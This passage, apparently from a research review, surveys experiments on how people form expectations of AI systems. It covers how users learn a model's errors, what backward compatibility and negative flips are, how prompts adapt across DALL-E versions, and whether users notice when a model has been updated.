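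Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an AI failing in ways a person wouldn't, as long as they can see the pattern. A calculator, for example, is nothing like a person, but everyone knows what it can do. In their experiment the pattern was easy to see, since the errors were all on the simplest or all on the most complex diagrams. They expect that errors tied to something less visible, such as unusual characters in a label, would put people off more.

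### Mistakes no person would make

The idea of projection also applies to the kind of mistake an AI makes. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this in mid-2024 with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to an answer that people have already checked, so its advice is good but sometimes answers a different question from the one the user asked.

The researchers picked five pairs of answers from real conversations. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally unhelpful, but one as more reasonable than the other. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where in the car to install the seat is useless, but a person might misunderstand the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food is just as useless and much stranger.

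They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three good answers followed by two useless ones. Half saw the more reasonable mistakes and half saw the stranger ones. Strange mistakes lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable ones did. When participants could choose between links to Dewey and to a collection of parenting articles, 49% of those who had seen reasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the choice of link is the more reliable result.

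Dewey answered the large majority of questions accurately, so people who gave up on it because of a strange mistake were rejecting a useful tool. They would then see no evidence of later improvements. The hot stove effect can begin this way, which suggests that a release could lose users if its mistakes were stranger, even if it made fewer of them.

### Expecting an AI to choose as people would

Some requests, such as choosing between a safe investment and a risky one, have no right answer because the best choice depends on what the user wants. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make such choices for themselves, in problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close to the average choice of OpenAI's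 GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that the AI would choose what they had chosen. He and colleagues found no evidence that experienced AI users predicted GPT-4o more accurately, or that they were much less prone to project their own preferences onto it.

They describe a person's prediction as

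*ρ* × own choice + (1 − *ρ*) × average human choice + *r* × AI's bias

where the AI's bias is the difference between its choice and the average human choice. For an accurate person, *ρ* is 0 and *r* is 1. Suppose the average person would give away $4 out of $10, the AI would give $6, and a particular user would give $1. If *ρ* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.25, the user expects the AI to give 0.5 + 2 + 0.5 = $3, half of what it would really give.

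In this model, an improvement in the AI can leave a user worse off. Suppose someone has average preferences and *r* = 0.5, and making a decision personally would give them a loss of 4, counting both effort and mistakes. If they delegate, their loss is the square of the AI's bias, but they expect only a quarter of that loss, because *r*² = 0.25. When the bias is 5, they expect a loss of 6.25 from delegating, so they decide for themselves. If a new version reduces the bias to 3.5, they expect a loss of about 3.1 and delegate, but their actual loss is about 12.3, roughly three times what it would have been had they decided for themselves.

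He and his colleagues accept that newer models may choose more like the average person, which would remove part of this error. They expect people to keep projecting their own preferences onto models for longer, because people with different preferences can't all be right about a model that gives the same answer to the same request.

### How far feedback corrects these beliefs

People correct their beliefs about how well an AI performs overall fairly quickly. In January 2023, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023). After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The AI's scores came from language models, much weaker than today's, that the researchers chose to match the human partners' accuracy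 in each topic.

Participants who never learned any scores thought an AI partner had beaten them by an average of 3.0 questions out of 12, compared with 0.8 for a human partner. Those who saw the real scores after each set made most of their corrections within the first four to six sets. After all 16 sets, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person. Kelly and colleagues also found that people expected an AI's performance to vary less across topics than a person's, even though the AI and human partners had similar scores in each topic.

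Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people could learn from longer experience which problems to give an AI. In August 2024 they had 117 participants assign 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to an AI or to a randomly chosen person, and showed them the result each time. Half were grade-school problems, which people solved 78% of the time, and half were high-school problems, which people solved 23% of the time. The AI solved both kinds 66% of the time, so the best policy was to give it only the high-school problems. At the end, participants made a final choice for each kind.

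The researchers presented the AI to half of the participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Of these participants, 55% chose the best policy and 34% gave the AI everything. The other half saw the same AI described as a black box, and 73% chose the best policy while 15% gave the AI everything. In an earlier, larger sample, the black-box description also reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it did not increase the share who chose the best policy. The researchers believe this was because participants couldn't tell which problems were hard for people, so they labelled the problems by school level in the second sample.

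Even a perfect learner could have struggled with this task. By the formula in the previous section, telling a success rate of 78% from one of 66% takes about 216 attempts by each, and participants saw only 30 grade-school results in total. They had to rely partly on prior expectations, and the black-box description seems to have led to better ones. Wrong choices also made little difference to the number of problems solved. A participant who gave the AI every problem would get an average of 13.2 out of 20 solved, compared with 14.4 under the best policy.

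Other evidence suggests that people often don't react to feedback at all. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed their earlier experiment, in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 7,200 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, their estimate did not change by even one point.

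These unmoved reports help explain why participants seemed to update at only about half the rate that the Beta-Bernoulli rule prescribes. Reports moved an average of 0.494 points for every point prescribed, but when the researchers counted only the reports that moved, the average was 0.949, close to the ideal. Most reports seem to stay the same while the rest move by about the right amount, rather than the average person making a half-sized correction each time.

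However, participants' beliefs may have changed even when their reports did not. Consider a careful learner who believes the AI is right 60% of the time, based on 50 past tasks. One more success should raise that belief to 60.8%. If this person reports only multiples of five, their report will not change from 60 to 65 until the fourth success in a row, even though their belief changes after each one. Some participants may also have been tired, or may have seen no point in moving a slider by one notch.

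The same example shows why 0.949 may be too high. When the report finally jumps by 5 points, the rule prescribes a change of less than 1 point for that trial. The rest of the jump is left over from earlier trials, so selecting only the reports that moved makes people look more responsive than they are.

At least some people would have been more accurate if they had changed their reports. Those whose reports never changed over a task's 30 trials were off by about 30 percentage points at both the start and the end. Those who changed their reports at least once started with a similar error and reduced it to 21 points. The feedback was equally surprising for both groups. AI literacy, enjoyment of hard thinking and general trust in automation did not separately predict whose reports would stay the same on a task. People changed their reports most often when the result differed greatly from what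 they had expected.

*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) found clearer signs of learning about the error boundary. The researchers gave 45 people 16 reading-comprehension questions, each about a passage of spoken French that Whisper, a speech-recognition system from 2022, had translated into English. Participants chose sentences for a professional to retranslate, and a separate program then answered the question from the resulting passage. Participants earned more if the answer was right and few sentences had been retranslated, so they did best by choosing only the sentences whose mistakes would make the answer wrong.

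Overall, participants earned more and chose more precisely over time. Those with intermediate French improved fastest. Fluent speakers also improved, though they may have done well from the beginning. But the 13 people with only basic French tended to earn less over time and to select more sentences than necessary. Participants in general found incomplete or unnatural sentences easiest to spot and had the most trouble with errors that depended on the topic.

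The study is small, and some of the improvement may have come from participants learning the scoring system. Whisper's mistakes had also spoiled 11 of the 16 passages, a far higher rate of harmful errors than most users would tolerate. Still, the difference between the language groups supports the theory that users need to be able to check a system's work. People with basic French could tell that something had gone wrong, but were less able to tell which sentence had caused the problem.

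### When capability rises unevenly

None of these researchers replaced the AI partway through, so their findings may not apply to new releases. If they do, they support the earlier prediction that users learn a new version's overall level of performance, perhaps within a few dozen checked tasks, well before they learn its error boundary. The user in the first hypothetical table, who assumed equal improvement on sums and source questions, made the kind of mistake these experiments would predict.

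Dreyfuss and Raux extend their theory to an AI that improves over time and conclude that people who project will adopt it too late and then use it for too much. They show that someone who projects completely never settles on using the AI for only one of two kinds of task, even when that would be best. If the AI seems more able than people, this person expects it to be better at everything, and if it seems less able, they expect it to be worse at everything.

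Suppose a manager can assign work either to people, who succeed on 78% of easy tasks and 23% of hard ones, or to an AI. The manager tests each version of the AI on both kinds of task and compares its average success rate with the human average of 50.5%. This comparison is a simple form of complete projection.

| Version | AI on easy tasks | AI on hard tasks | AI's average | Manager's choice | Best choice |
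|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 45% | People for everything | AI for hard tasks only |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | AI for everything | AI for hard tasks only |
| 3 | 85% | 80% | 82.5% | AI for everything | AI for everything |

The manager under-relies on version 1 and over-relies on version 2. When version 2 arrives, success on easy tasks falls from 78% to 60%, even though the AI has improved at them. The manager might not see this as a problem, because success across all tasks rises from 50.5% to 60%. By version 3 the AI is better than people at both kinds of task, and the manager makes the right choice without having learned anything about the boundary.

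Publicity could make these errors larger. Developers like to announce successes on problems that people find very hard, and people infer the most from these results. A high exam score may therefore raise expectations for simple tasks at which the new version is no better than the old one. Failures at simple tasks lower expectations. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed an MBA course but could not count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Someone who heard only about the counting failure would probably underestimate its business knowledge.

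Vafa and colleagues found that, for most pairs of questions, an AI's performance on one did not change what people expected of it on the other. So if a release improves at mathematics, users will probably expect more of it in physics but not in literary criticism. They would then be too optimistic about tasks that resemble the improved ones and would underestimate the AI on unrelated tasks that had also improved.

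## Experiments on how much of a model's improvement depends on the user adapting

The experiments in the previous section kept the AI fixed. Two other teams compared people's results with an older and a newer version, and their findings seem to conflict. In the first experiment, some people did worse with a more accurate AI because it contradicted what they had learned. In the second, people got better results from a newer model, and about half of the gain came from changes in what they typed.

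### When an update contradicts what people have learned

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied updates in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* using the assembly-line game described earlier, in which an AI called Marvin advises players on whether objects are defective. They built the game on a platform called CAJA, which sets the correct answers at random so that nobody can learn to do the task alone. The only thing players can learn is when to accept Marvin's advice. Marvin's errors follow a rule about visible features. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square and right about everything else.

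The same team's workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes an experiment on the effects of updating Marvin. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, played 150 rounds. Marvin was right 80% of the time until an update at round 75 raised its accuracy to 85%. For one group, the update was compatible with the old version, meaning it added no new errors. For example, Marvin might go from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small ones. For another group, the update was incompatible, and Marvin began to fail on objects it had judged correctly before. For a third group, accuracy rose but the error boundary stayed the same.

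Players with the compatible update did better than players whose Marvin never changed. Players with the incompatible update did worse than the players with the unchanged Marvin, even though their own Marvin was more accurate. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a plain-language account of the research, shows the incompatible group's performance falling after round 75, then later levelling off as they learned the new boundary.

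Old habits could be so costly because players gained 4 cents for accepting correct advice but lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. The table gives the average earnings per object under these payoffs for a player who had learned the first boundary perfectly, assuming that all errors after the incompatible update are on objects Marvin used to get right.

| | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
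|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 3.2 cents | 3.2 cents |
| After it, with the same habits | 3.2 cents | 0.2 cents |
| After it, with the new boundary learned | 3.4 cents | 3.4 cents |

A player who keeps the old habits accepts Marvin's advice on 80% of objects. After the incompatible update, the accepted advice is right for 65% of all objects and wrong for 15%, so the player earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object.

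In this experiment, learning the new boundary perfectly would add only 0.2 cents per object, or 15 cents over the last 75 rounds. A single wrong acceptance costs 16 cents, so a player who had to discover the new errors by making them could hardly profit from relearning before the game ended. Someone who accepted five wrong answers while relearning would need 400 rounds to earn back the 80 cents. The experiment shows that a better AI can leave people worse off, but the size of the harm depends heavily on the price of mistakes and the length of the game.

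### Scoring an update's compatibility

The backward-compatibility score, *C*, is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version keeps. Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 90, but the new one fails 8 that the old one got right. It keeps 72 of the original 80, so *C* = 72/80 = 0.90. Errors fall from 20 to 10, but 8 of those 10 are on cases where users had good reason to trust the system. A user who had learned to check exactly the 20 cases that the old version got wrong would have missed no errors before the update but would miss 8 after it.

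In this example, a compatibility score of 0.90 is what one would expect if the new version's errors had nothing to do with the old version's. The new version is right on 90% of the old version's successes (72 of 80) and 90% of its failures (18 of 20), so knowing where the old version failed doesn't help predict where the new one will. A compatibility score is more informative when compared with the new version's accuracy. If the score is well above that accuracy, some of what users know about the old boundary still applies.

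The score covers every case the old version got right, including cases that a particular user never trusted it with. Bansal and colleagues also define *local* compatibility, which considers only the cases that the old version got right and the user trusted it with. If our user had always checked the 8 cases that the new version fails, the update would not harm her. Developers with many users can rarely track what each one believes, so they usually have to rely on the overall score.

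The researchers tested how compatible ordinary updates are by training pairs of models to predict whether a convict would reoffend, a borrower would fail to repay, or a hospital patient would die. The first model in each pair learned from 200 examples and the second from 5,000. The researchers measured how well each model ranked people by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Prediction | Type of model | First version's performance | Second version's performance | Compatibility |
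|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Hospital death | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Hospital death | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every second version was better overall, but each got many cases wrong that the first version had gotten right. The worst one failed 60% of those cases. The performance scale measures ranking, not the share of right answers, so it can't serve as the comparison for compatibility suggested above. The second versions were also trained on 25 times as much data, which is an unusually drastic update.

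### Training a new version to keep the old one's successes

Standard training ignores the old version entirely. Bansal and colleagues changed this by adding a penalty for new errors:

total penalty = *L* + *λD*

Here *L* is the usual penalty for giving the right answer too low a probability. *D* equals *L* on cases the old version got right and zero on all others. The developer chooses *λ*, and a mistake on a case the old version got right counts 1 + *λ* times as much as the same mistake on any other case. For example, if the new version gives the right answer a probability of 20%, *L* is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. With *λ* = 1, the total penalty is about 3.2 if the old version got the case right.

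The researchers gradually raised *λ* on all three datasets. At first, compatibility rose with little loss of predictive performance, but beyond roughly the middle of the curve, further gains in compatibility reduced performance more. They also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's predicted probabilities. This worked less well, partly because it made the new version more likely to repeat the old one's mistakes.

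Developers could instead teach users about each update. Bansal and colleagues doubt that this is practical when updates are frequent, because an update can move the error boundary in many places at once and developers often can't summarise the changes in terms people understand.

### New errors in newer language models

Later researchers call a case that goes from right to wrong a *negative flip*, but they don't all calculate the rate of these flips in the same way. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of negative flips by all cases, which gives 8% in the example above. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the cases the old version got right, which gives 10%, or exactly 1 − *C*.

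Negative flips are common in language models too. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports rates above 60% for some combinations of task and update, with more flips when the new version is only slightly better. It reduced flips with a small add-on trained for compatibility, while mostly keeping the performance gains. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) mixes the internal numbers of the old and new models. In models that sort texts into categories, this cut negative flips by up to a factor of three without losing the accuracy gains.

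The best recent evidence on commercial models comes from Xu and Wu's *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026). In July and August 2026, they asked three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 900 questions. Each model got every question 50 times, because its answers to the same question can vary. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the success rate changed between models by at least 20 percentage points and by more than chance would explain.

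| Upgrade | Type of question | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
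| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

After every upgrade, the model did reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others. In the most lopsided case, the move to GPT-5.5 raised the average mathematics score by 7.3 points but worsened performance on 6% of the questions. The shares of questions that changed are probably higher than for everyday requests, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

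Some of the losses could break a program that expected answers in the old format, even though a person reading the answers might not notice them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 at following instructions when the scoring required the exact format, but only 0.04 points lower when the scoring ignored superficial differences in format.

The wording of a prompt also affects how often a new model fails at tasks its predecessor got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tests models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite made errors on 5.7% of the judgments that its predecessor, version 3.1, had got right (a compatibility of about 0.94). With another prompt, this error rate was much higher for nearly all the model families tested.

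Users would have trouble predicting which correct answers will become wrong after an update. Sheng and Lu tried to predict these errors in openly available models using internal data, such as the probability a model gave to each word. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. Comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often with harder mathematics and programming, but no measure worked best on every task, and combining several rarely helped. In one example, the old version of a model called Qwen correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new one answered "howler monkey". A user who sees only the new answer has none of the internal data Sheng and Lu used.

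These studies confirm Bansal and colleagues' claim that better models still introduce new errors. Bansal and colleagues also argue that such errors make people's results worse, but the studies don't test this because they measure only the models.

### Old prompts on a new image model

Bansal and colleagues' players could only accept or reject advice. Users of a chatbot or image generator also write the request, so they can adapt by asking differently. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this adaptation matters.

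In December 2023, 1,893 people recruited through Prolific tried to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned each person DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden step in which the language model GPT-4 rewrote the prompt. Participants didn't know which version they were using. They had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts, saw the image after each one, and could win an $8 bonus if their best image was among the top 20%. The generator had no memory of earlier attempts, so each prompt had to be complete. To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and used a computer model to measure their average similarity to the target.

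People using DALL-E 3 produced modestly closer matches than those using DALL-E 2. Their average similarity was 0.0164 higher, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and the difference grew as they went on. The share of nouns and adjectives stayed about the same, which suggests that the extra words added detail rather than padding.

To find out how much of the gain came from the longer prompts, the researchers ran each group's prompts on the other group's model:

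| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by DALL-E 2 users | Starting point | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written by DALL-E 3 users | No detectable difference | +0.0164 |

Running DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3 added 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain. Jahani and colleagues call this the model effect. The other 49%, the prompting effect, came from the prompts people wrote while using DALL-E 3. Someone who moved to DALL-E 3 but kept writing DALL-E 2 prompts would therefore get about half of the gain.

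The longer prompts produced no detectable gain on DALL-E 2, so the second half of the improvement required both the new prompts and the new model. Changing the prompts first and the model second would attribute nearly all of the gain to the model. The results therefore don't show that better prompts were worth as much as a better model.

The 49% figure is also imprecise. The reported *p*-value of 0.024 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.007 on the prompting effect of 0.0079, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 90% of the average gain.

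The hidden rewriting cut the benefit of DALL-E 3 by 58%, from 0.0164 to 0.0069, although it was meant to save users this work. GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning, which might make a picture more attractive but makes an exact copy less likely. Participants also couldn't see the rewritten prompt, so they found it harder to work out which of their own words had produced a result.

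Writing more is not always the sensible response to a better model. Jahani and colleagues represent the quality of the result as

*Q* = 1 − *e*^(−*θsx*)

where *θ* is the model's capability, *s* the user's skill and *x* the user's effort. If each unit of effort costs *k*, the best amount of effort is *x* = ln(*θs*/*k*) / (*θs*). When effort is cheap, this amount falls as the model improves. With *s* = 1 and *k* = 0.05, for example, raising *θ* from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the best effort from 4.6 to 3.5. Quality would rise from 0.90 to 0.97 if the user kept working as hard as before, but rises only to 0.94 because the user takes part of the improvement as saved work. In this case the prompting effect is negative, and the user is still better off. The experiment's bonus gave people a reason to keep trying that they may not have in everyday use.

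### A second experiment and a commercial test

The 2026 journal version of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* adds an experiment from the summer of 2025, in which 1,857 people used the same three systems to design logos for invented organisations. A brewery, for example, might ask for a logo with a pine tree, hops and barley. There was no target image, so a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, picked the better logo from each pair it was shown.

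DALL-E 3 also did better, and its users again wrote prompts about 25% longer, but this time the old prompts captured almost all of the benefit. The new model accounted for 92.7% of the gain and the new prompts for 7.2%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On the usual version of the researchers' scale, a typical DALL-E 3 logo would beat a typical DALL-E 2 logo 69% of the time, or 68% with the old prompts. Automatic rewriting did no detectable harm.

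The researchers conclude that adapting prompts matters when a task has a fixed goal and matters much less when it is open-ended. This is plausible, since an extra detail in a prompt can bring a copy closer to its target but won't necessarily make a logo better. But the evidence is weaker than the contrast between 49% and 7% suggests. The same rough calculation as before gives a range of zero to about 16% for logos, which overlaps with the range for copied images. Judging logos is also subjective, and human raters often disagreed about them.

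A commercial test fits the explanation less well. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month for customer-service staff. The system has to answer from documents it is given, so its goal is fixed. Yet most of the newer models they scored gave more correct answers than Claude 3 Haiku with the old prompt. Claude 4.5 Haiku improved by an estimated 13 percentage points on the company's own questions and by 8 on a public test.

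Casey and colleagues then tried to adapt the prompt to another candidate, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, by hand and with two automatic tools. None of the new prompts was clearly better on both sets of questions. Prompts from one of the tools raised the estimated share of correct answers on the company's questions, but they also made the model say "I don't know" more often and did not improve its results on the public test. The test sets were too small to rule out a modest gain. The old prompt did not suit every model. Qwen3-32B needed added examples of the required format, and two of OpenAI's open models could not follow that format reliably and were excluded.

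Whether the goal is fixed may therefore matter less than whether the old prompt leaves out something the new model could use. The company's prompt already contained detailed instructions, and the system supplied the source documents. But people describing a picture to DALL-E 2 had little reason to include details it couldn't draw.

### How far the two results conflict

Jahani and colleagues' method can also be applied to the Marvin game. The AI first improves while the user's habits stay fixed, and then the user adapts. The Marvin figures come from the calculation above, and the image figures come from the experiments.

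| Task | Gain with old habits | Further gain from adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Copying an image | 51% of the total | 49% of the total |
| Designing a logo | 93% of the total | 7% of the total |
| Marvin, compatible update | None | 0.2 cents per object |
| Marvin, incompatible update | A loss of 3.0 cents per object | 3.2 cents per object |

On this reading, the two results are compatible. The effect of a better model on people who keep their old habits can range from harm to nearly the whole improvement, depending largely on the consequences of a mistake. A bad image used up one of at least ten attempts, and the person could see that it was bad and try again. Marvin's players found out whether the advice was right only after they had accepted it, and a wrong acceptance lost them four times what a right one earned. Copying a picture is like asking a chatbot to redraft a letter until it reads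 well, while accepting Marvin's advice is more like sending on a summary without checking it.

The experiments also tested different kinds of learning. Marvin's players had 75 rounds to form a habit and then had to undo it. Jahani and colleagues' participants used one model throughout, so they never had to unlearn anything. The replayed prompts only stand in for a user who changes models and keeps prompting as before. A real user would see DALL-E 3's first images and could start adjusting at once, which should bring the benefit above 51%. But someone with a year of DALL-E 2 habits might adjust more slowly than a newcomer, and neither experiment measures that difference. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) finds in real chat logs that people varied their wording when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

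People can continue to distrust an AI even as they get better at judging when it is right. In the betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people who saw an AI give a run of confident but wrong answers became worse at judging when it was right. Their judgment began to recover after about 25 further rounds, but they kept betting less on its answers, which reduced their earnings. Users may likewise learn where a new version succeeds and still use it too little.

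People can also adapt to a new model without knowing it is new. Participants in Jahani and colleagues' study didn't know which model they had, and nobody told them that DALL-E 3 could handle more detail. They wrote longer prompts because of the images they saw. Better use of a new model therefore doesn't prove that a person has noticed a change. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) tests separately whether people notice a change by switching models without telling them.

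Neither experiment let users adapt by choosing what to use the AI for. Marvin's players had to judge whatever object came next, and each participant in the image experiment had a single picture to copy. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) analyses mathematically what happens when users can choose. If they have stopped asking for things the old model couldn't do, replaying their old requests can't reveal the new model's improvement, and even a live trial may miss it at first.

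When users do become more ambitious, a better model can seem worse, as in Vafa and colleagues' mathematics example. In Li's version, two models write emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the stronger one writes excellent drafts more often, which encourages people to try something harder. It produces a usable draft for 70% of difficult requests, compared with 30% for the weaker model. Over two rounds, however, the stronger model's success rate is about 81%, compared with 87% for the weaker one, because its users have moved on to harder work. A company that judged them by this rate would keep the weaker model, and a user who judged them by how often they fail could make the same mistake.

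## Experiments on whether users notice that a model has changed

In *What Lies Beneath?* (2025), a study of face recognition, Mohanty, Lim and Luther asked participants whether the model had changed. Participants did no better than guessing, yet they rated the newer model higher. Jahani and colleagues did not ask people whether they had noticed a newer model.

### Guessing whether the model had changed

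The researchers asked 252 people to identify faces in photographs from the American Civil War. In each of eight trials, a participant saw one portrait and a ranked list of similar faces from an online archive, and looked for other photos of the same person. The list came from one of two Microsoft models, one from 2017 and the other from 2021. The researchers chose the model at random for each trial and did not tell participants which it was. After each trial, participants rated the model's accuracy from −100 to 100. From the second trial onwards, they also judged whether the model was the same as in the previous trial.

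Participants judged correctly in 48.87% of 1,764 comparisons. They were right 56.98% of the time when the model had changed and 38.38% when it had not. The researchers conclude that participants were better at recognising a change than the absence of one. A simpler explanation is that participants tended to say "changed" either way, since they said it in 57% of comparisons when the model had changed and 62% when it hadn't. The percentages imply that the model had changed in about 995 of the comparisons, so someone who always answered "changed" would have been right 56% of the time.

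| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches that the model returned | 54% | 76% |
| Participants' average accuracy rating | 18.32 | 33.62 |
| Returned matches that participants found | 56.05% | 62.64% |
| Participants' claimed matches that were correct | 80.59% | 81.10% |

Individual ratings varied so much that participants could rate the new model higher on average without being able to tell when it arrived. The reported statistics imply a standard deviation of about 56 points, nearly four times the gap between the two models. If the ratings were roughly normal and independent, a trial with the new model would be rated higher than a trial with the old one only about 58% of the time. The gap is clear when ratings are averaged over 2,016 trials, even though it is almost undetectable from one trial with each model.

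Participants based their guesses on those same noisy ratings. The more their ratings of two trials differed, the more likely they were to say that the model had changed. But the ratings also depended heavily on the portrait. Each match a participant found raised the rating by about 24 points, and some portraits had no known match in the archive. Moving from an easy portrait to a hard one could therefore feel like a change of model. Under the same rough assumptions, someone who said "changed" whenever two ratings differed by more than 43 points would say it about 60% of the time when the model had changed and 59% of the time when it hadn't.

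Judging a level of performance and noticing a change in it require different evidence. An estimate of the level can draw on every trial, so luck partly cancels out. Noticing a change means comparing two particular moments, and each comparison here rested on one trial per model. By the formula in the theory section, telling success rates of 54% and 76% apart takes about 70 trials per model.

Participants also judged the models' level more accurately as a group than individually. With about four trials per model, only around two-thirds of them would have given the new model a higher average rating. The study shows that people ranked the models correctly, but not that they were well calibrated, because a rating of 34 on this scale doesn't correspond to any rate of success.

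### Shorter lists and better matches

The new model also returned far fewer faces than the old one, with averages of 20 and 378 for the 20 portraits in the study. Participants saw both counts on the screen, along with the response times, when they compared two trials.

Participants failed to use this difference as a clue in their guesses. Going by the published counts, attributing every list of more than 35 faces to the old model would have been right about three-quarters of the time, although that cut-off is easy to choose with hindsight. In two of four groups, the researchers also delayed one model's results to 12 seconds while the other took 3 to 5, so response time alone was enough to identify the model. Neither clue predicted whether people said "changed". Participants had no particular reason to trust the clues, since the old model returned 849 faces for one portrait and only 4 for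 another. Still, their guesses would probably have been no better without the clues.

The list lengths are a bigger problem for the ratings. A short list spares people hundreds of wrong faces, so they may have been rewarding brevity instead of better matches. When the researchers controlled for the number of results, the new model still rated about 14 points higher, and longer lists had slightly higher ratings. However, the same analysis also controlled for scrolling, which long lists require and which lowered ratings. List length and model also overlap so much that no statistical adjustment can fully separate their effects. Cutting both lists to the same length would have been a cleaner test, but the researchers wanted to test the models as real users would encounter them.

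They describe the improvement in people's results as marginal, which may understate how much the new model helped. Their measure of recall covers only the correct matches that the model put on the list, so it leaves out the main benefit of the better model, which is that it listed more of them. Multiplying the first and third rows of the table suggests that people would find roughly 48% of all correct matches with the new model and 30% with the old. These figures are approximate because they combine averages across portraits that differ widely, but the gain resembles the one from old prompts in the image experiment.

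With the new model, participants scrolled past about 12 fewer results, spent 17 seconds less on each trial and were more willing to declare a match. Believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to what they did.

Because the set-up differs from an ordinary release, regular users could be better or worse than participants at noticing a change. In the experiment, the model could switch at any trial. A regular user has months with one version before a single change, which should make the change easier to notice. But nobody asks a regular user after every task whether the model has changed, which could make it harder. Participants showed no sign of improving over their seven comparisons, but seven is too few to say much about long-term users.

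### Ten regular users who knew about the new model

In the second study, users did not have to notice the new model themselves. Civil War Photo Sleuth, the website behind the archive, added the new model in April 2023 and kept the old one, with a button to switch between them. Mohanty and colleagues recruited ten active users and told them that a "new model" was available, but not how it differed. Over two weeks, each user investigated ten photos with both models and kept a diary.

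Seven of the ten users generally favoured the new model. For individual photos, users chose the new model 54 times, the old one 27 times and both 19 times. Many liked the shorter lists. One user gave up looking for close matches after about 50 faces, but another preferred the old model partly because a match deep in a long list made searching "much more enjoyable". One noticed little difference.

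The users also developed folk theories about how the models worked, and these conflicted:

- One user thought the new model was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths, another thought it looked first at hairstyle, and a third thought it focused on facial hair.
- Two thought the old model paid special attention to hats.
- One suspected that the new model read words written on the photographs.
- Two found the old model slower, although both models took the same time to return results. One of them explained that it felt slower because it produced so many more faces.

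These users had a reason to compare the two models because they had been told about the new one, and the button let them do it. The comparison was sometimes useful, as when one user found a match near the top of the old model's list that the new model had missed. On each of the researchers' 20 test portraits, the new model had returned at least as large a share of the correct matches as the old one, so the test hadn't revealed this loss of backward compatibility. Using both models, as another user recommended, is a sensible response to such losses.

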